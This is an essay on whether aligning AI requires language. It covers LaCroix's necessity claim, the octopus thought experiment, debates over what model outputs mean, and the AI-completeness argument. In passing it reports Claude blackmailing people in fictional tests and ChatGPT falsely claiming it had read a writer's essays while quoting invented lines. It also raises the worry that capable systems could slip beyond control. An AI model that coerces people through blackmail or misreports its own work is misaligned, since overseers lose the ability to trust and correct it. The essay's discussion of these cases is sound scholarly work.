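The best defence of language is that people can use it to clear up misunderstandings, so no single sentence has to be unambiguous. A sitter who isn't sure what "comfortable" means can ask whether 19 degrees is warm enough. If the owner comes home to a stuffy room, they can explain that "keep the windows shut" was only meant to keep the rain out.

Questions are particularly useful for situations that haven't come up yet. The sitter can ask what to do if the neighbour wants to borrow the ladder, while someone who can only watch has to wait until the neighbour turns up. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one of the 1,024 evenings the owner might want. The owner could answer by nodding, but the sitter would still need some way to describe the possibilities.

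Giving a reason can settle several questions at once. If a homeowner tells a house sitter "keep the windows shut, because the damp gets into the piano", the sitter can infer that the cello should be kept out of the damp too, and that the windows can be open while the piano is away for repair. It's hard to think of a gesture that would convey both.

Repair doesn't always require a natural language, however. The homesigners in the false-belief studies noticed when somebody hadn't understood a gesture and tried another. A person can also correct a robot by pushing its arm away from a laptop. In both cases, as in conversation, each party can respond to the other, which a written note or a recorded demonstration doesn't allow. Some of the advantage of talking over showing may therefore arise because the talking is two-way and the showing is one-way.

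In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) tried to make this kind of repair systematic. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' cooperative game, the human's goal never changes and comes from a list the robot already has. But in a conversation, somebody might ask for cake ingredients, then decide on a vanilla cake for 12, and mention only later that it can't contain dairy. So Ma and colleagues extend the game by replacing the fixed goal with a set of goals, written in ordinary language, that can grow and shrink.

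After each exchange, a language model proposes sets of goals that would fit what the person has said, including some that the person hasn't stated. It removes those that no longer fit, and compares the rest in pairs. In each comparison, the likelier set gets two points for and the other gets two against. If both seem equally likely, each gets one point for, and if both seem equally unlikely, each gets one against. A set with α points for and β against then scores

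$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

A set that wins three comparisons, is rated equally likely in one and loses one has seven points for and two against, so it scores 0.78. The agent acts on sets that score highly with little uncertainty, and can ask the person about the others.

Ma and colleagues tested this on grocery shopping, household tasks for a simulated robot, and programming. In each area, at least one version of the method did as well as or better than agents that worked from the whole conversation or a summary of it, at a slightly higher cost. But language models played the users and did most of the judging. In a small check, people's ratings of the shopping and robot results mostly agreed with the model's. The method also scored far higher on whether a judge could trace its actions to its goals, but the scoring penalised any agent that didn't display its goals, so this result was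 almost guaranteed.

A separate test used 30 multiple-choice questions. When the right answer was certain to be among 20 candidates, comparing them in pairs found it every time, while asking a model directly for the most likely one worked about 60 per cent of the time. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, the pairwise method was right only 33 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a model that simply answered the question. So the difficult part was coming up with the right answer as a candidate. A sitter likewise can't ask whether the owner meant something the sitter has never considered.

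Ma and colleagues also point out that language-model agents often make confident assumptions early in a conversation about what a user wants, and then fail to recover. In the 2025 study they cite, Philippe Laban and colleagues found that models did 39 per cent worse on average when users revealed a task over several messages instead of all at once. Newer models may well do better, but the result shows that an agent that can hold a conversation can't necessarily use it to repair misunderstandings.

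Repair also has to begin before the mistake does harm. Someone who means quus by "plus" has no reason to ask about it, and nobody will correct them until they add a number that is 57 or larger. If the sitter and the owner understand "a small dose" of insulin differently, they may find out only when the cat collapses. The owner could prevent this by asking the sitter to demonstrate measuring a dose beforehand.

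## Whether language models have the language the claim requires

A heating system run by a language model could also ask what "comfortable" means before it sets the thermostat. Most people would say it was using language, but LaCroix would disagree, however sensible the question was.

### Meaningless output and functional understanding

LaCroix calls language models "impressive syntax engines" whose output is literally meaningless. They learn which words plausibly follow which, and the people who read their sentences supply the meaning. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* gives the example of an image generator that produces several pictures of white men when asked for a self-portrait. This shows only that such pictures often accompany the word "self-portrait" in its training data, not that the program thinks it is a white man. LaCroix concludes that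 progress in language models is no reason for optimism about alignment.

In the same part of the 2024 article, however, LaCroix writes that the arguments for the necessity claim require no more than "mere functional understanding" of language, at least for certain forms of misalignment caused by missing information. LaCroix doesn't define the phrase, but it presumably means responding to sentences appropriately, whatever happens inside the system. If the owner types "keep the living room at 19 degrees unless my mother is staying", and the heating system sets the right temperature on the right days, it understands the sentence functionally.

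The two statements are consistent if the models of 2024 lacked even functional understanding, and LaCroix writes that they failed to show understanding of any form. But better models could make that claim false, because it is about what models can do. The argument that their output is meaningless is about how developers train them, so it would apply equally to a model that never misinterpreted an instruction. If functional understanding is enough for alignment, we can't tell from this argument whether a model has it. The phrase "certain forms" leaves room for robust alignment to need something more, but LaCroix doesn't say what that would be.

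### The octopus on the cable

LaCroix relies here on Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, who define meaning as a relation between expressions and what people use them to get across:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Understanding an expression means recovering the communicative intent behind it. If the owner says "it's stuffy in here" and the sitter opens a window, the sitter has recovered the intent. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on expressions can't learn which intents go with them.

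"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that knows no English taps the cable. It is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

Small talk goes well because a reply only has to fit the messages before it. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it can send "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in reply to similar messages. A accepts this because A assumes the sender meant something by it. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't connect the words to sticks or bears,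 so it can't help.

Bender and Koller argue that listening for longer wouldn't solve this, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. It's doubtful that the octopus would need to memorise every reply, because a sitter who knows the 20 words for the owner's evenings can understand combinations they have never heard, and a statistical learner might find general patterns too.

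Bender and Koller tried the bear problem on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and one of its answers was to punch the bear and run to the store. GPT-2 also failed in all five attempts to complete "Three plus five equals", a problem they thought was beyond any pure language model. Later models can easily do both. Their success doesn't refute the argument about meaning, because its supporters can say that these tasks never required understanding. Similarly, Bender and Koller say they would conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding if programs trained on separate texts in two languages learned to translate as well as other systems.

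Their argument also covers only systems trained purely to predict text. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from photographs, from tests that show what a computer program should output, or from conversations labelled as successful or not. Preference data resemble those labels, since people judge whether a reply gave the user what they wanted. OpenAI used such data to train ChatGPT, which LaCroix uses as an example of a model whose output is meaningless, so the argument doesn't straightforwardly apply to ChatGPT.

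### Where a model's words could get their meaning

One reply is that words get much of their meaning from their relations to other words and concepts. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, point out that we understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. A postage stamp could be made of glass, or be a scent used by intelligent ants, and still count as a stamp because you pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. Text contains many relations like these. On this view, the octopus knows quite a lot about coconuts, though not what they look like.

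van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe some evidence for this. Models trained only on text represent colour words in a pattern that resembles human colour perception. Researchers also gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words, such as "left" or "north", in a grid written out as text. It could then use direction words that weren't in the examples, even when the researchers rotated the grid, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction. The model seems to have learned from text how directions relate to each other, and needed only a few examples to connect them to a particular grid.

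Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, offer a different reply. They accept that words must refer to things in the world, but deny that the speaker needs any experience of those things. If ants happen to leave tracks in the sand that spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", the tracks don't mean anything. But if Luke reads that sentence in an article and texts it, he has said something false about the mathematician Peano (Gödel proved it), even though he knows nothing else about him. Luke's use of the name refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Language models get their words from the same community, so their words may refer too.

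Mandelkern and Linzen claim only to have defeated one argument that models' words don't refer, not to have shown that they do. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports a further difficulty: the philosopher Hilary Putnam thought speakers must intend to use a word for the same thing as everyone else. It's controversial whether models can have such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think language models can't have intentions, so nothing they write has meaning. Suppose Sita says "a bat is stuck in the window", believing she sees the animal, when it's actually a cricket bat. Most of us would say her statement is false, because she meant the animal. If a model with no intentions produces the sentence, nothing determines which kind of bat it is about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words,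 since any string of letters could mean something different in another language. They think it takes an intention to settle which language someone is using.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reply that meaning is a "low bar", which chatbots clear because of the social conventions and mechanical processes that also underlie human speech. In one example, a writer asked ChatGPT in 2025 to help her choose which essays to send to an agent. It wrote that it had read every word, and it quoted lines that weren't in the essays. We can call these statements false only if they have their ordinary meanings. Developers who want honest models therefore already assume that what the models write can be true or false.

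The third reply is that many models are no longer in the octopus's position. They take in images and sound, and agents built from them can act. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that an agent that deletes a file and then can't open it gets feedback from the world about the word "delete". But most of this feedback reaches the model as text, and it changes the model's weights only if developers use it for further training. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no test of whether acting improves a model's internal representations.

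Philosophers may not settle this soon, but LaCroix's argument doesn't depend on the answer. It concerns whether information gets from one party to the other, and even Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain knowledge from a model's output. Their argument also matters mainly when the model is speaking. When the owner tells the heating system about the mother's visit, the owner's words have meaning on every theory discussed here. Alignment then depends on whether the system can use those words to work out what the owner wants.

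### Following instructions for the first time

A good test of functional understanding uses instructions that a model can't follow by repeating familiar patterns. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to several models in ordinary English and asked them to write in those languages, without showing them any examples. (A "stochastic parrot" is a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning.) The languages' rules were so unusual that familiar word patterns often led to wrong answers.

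Zimmerman and colleagues collected 50 answers from each model for each rule. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. Even a version of Llama trained only to predict text shifted its answers toward the rules, though less than the other models did. The researchers call this evidence of abstraction based on meaning but not of humanlike understanding.

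They tested older models, including GPT-4o. The best models of late 2026 can do considerably more. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, for example, wrote their programs for the cooperative kitchen game from rules in English, and it's hard to see how they could have done so without a functional understanding of those rules.

That understanding is uneven, however. van Duijn and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. Later models that reason before answering do much better, but they are still more accurate when the answer is a likely sentence. Other models correctly defined a rhyme scheme and then failed to use it. This should worry an owner, because the instructions that matter most may concern unlikely events. Still, these are failures of reliability,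 and people also misread unusual instructions.

### The argument from AI-completeness

LaCroix's pessimism about alignment has a second source, which doesn't depend on whether models' words have meaning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2014 that fully human-level language is AI-complete. Anyone who built a system with it would either have built one that could do everything else people can do, or be a very short step from doing so. The preprint combines this with the necessity claim, which gives a chain of conditions:

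$$\text{robustly aligned} \Rightarrow \text{has language} \Rightarrow \text{about human-level} \Rightarrow \text{possibly beyond control}$$

If all three links hold, nobody can robustly align a system until someone has built one that people may be unable to control. That is the wrong order, because people most need a system to share their goals when they can't stop it. Developers also couldn't practise robust alignment on weaker systems first.

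In the preprint, LaCroix says only that robust alignment "may be impossible" before such a system exists. In the 2024 article, LaCroix goes further, writing that if language is AI-complete, this suggests that "value alignment is impossible for suitably complex AI systems." That doesn't follow, because if language is as hard as human-level AI, it will arrive when human-level AI does, and nothing in the argument prevents developers from aligning the system then.

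The first link is the necessity claim. The second, that language is AI-complete, looks weaker than it did in 2014. Computer scientists call a problem "complete" for a class when they can prove that solving it would solve every other problem in the class. Nobody has such a proof for language, and LaCroix acknowledges that AI-completeness is only an informal analogy. Models have held fluent conversations for several years without being able to do everything people can. For example, Xu and Wu's robots failed at most of their tasks even with complete instructions.

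Bostrom's defenders can say that fluent conversation falls short of full mastery, and that a few years may still count as a short step. Models have improved quickly at other things. But if only full mastery of language is AI-complete, anyone making the argument has to show that alignment requires full mastery. LaCroix's remark about functional understanding suggests that less than full mastery might be enough.

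The third link doesn't hold for present systems. Developers choose what their models learn, give them standing instructions and retrain them when they misbehave, as Anthropic did after Claude's blackmail in fictional tests. So some systems use language, at least functionally, and remain largely under their developers' control. The preprint allows for this possibility and says it would leave room for work on alignment. But the blackmail shows that control of today's models is imperfect, and this control may not carry over to more capable ones.

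### The choice for a defender of the claim

If language models have the language that the claim requires, they already meet LaCroix's condition, so the claim gives no reason to think that aligning them is impossible. Aligning them may still be very hard, since language isn't sufficient for alignment, but the difficulty must come from something other than a lack of language, such as goals that training failed to instil.

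If language models lack the language the claim requires, the claim implies that nobody can robustly align them, and a single robustly aligned language model would refute it. No one has clearly produced one for complicated, high-stakes work. Even the best results from training on written principles don't rule out serious misbehaviour in untested situations. So the claim hasn't yet been refuted, but a defender who thinks language models lack this language must expect developers to keep failing to align them robustly.

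A defender could instead say that language comes in degrees and that models have some of it. LaCroix already treats alignment as a matter of degree, so this reply is a natural one. On this version of the claim, closer alignment requires greater linguistic ability. Researchers could test this by looking for a model that follows new instructions less well than another but serves its principal better on the same complicated tasks. If they found one, they would still have to check that its linguistic ability fell below the level the claim requires, so a defender would first need to specify that level.

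### What would count against the claim

LaCroix writes that if a future model demonstrably understood language and brought us closer to aligned AI, this would be further evidence for the claim. There are four possible results for any given model:

| | Robustly aligned | Not robustly aligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Has language** | Fits the claim | Fits the claim |
| **Lacks language** | Refutes the claim | Fits the claim |

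The success LaCroix describes belongs in the top-left cell. It fits the claim but supports it only weakly. If every model capable of complicated work can also use language, any robustly aligned one will have language whether or not alignment depends on it. To get stronger support, researchers would have to find that similar models without language consistently fall short of robust alignment.

Only a robustly aligned model without language would count against the claim, and a defender can dismiss any such case by treating robust alignment as proof that the model had language after all. The preprint's footnote that any sufficiently general solution is "inherently linguistic" makes this easier. To prevent it, both sides have to agree on a test for language before they know how well aligned the model is.

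LaCroix faces a trade-off in choosing a test for whether models have language. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reports one philosopher's conclusion that behaviour alone can't settle whether models really take part in our language. If language requires something that behaviour can't reveal, such as the right intentions, a defender of the claim can keep denying that models have language however well they perform. But then any language model that turned out to be aligned would be a counterexample. If following new instructions is enough, today's best models pass, and the claim gives no reason for pessimism about aligning them. LaCroix can't use the strict standard to argue that models lack language and then switch to the lenient one when a model turns out to be aligned.

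Using the lenient standard, researchers could train a model to do a complicated, high-stakes job, then disable its ability to follow new sentences, leaving it in the position of the sitter who has a stroke. If the model still did what its principal wanted, even in new situations, that result would refute the claim as LaCroix words it. To rule out that the model needed language to learn the job, they would have to train a second model that never processed language.
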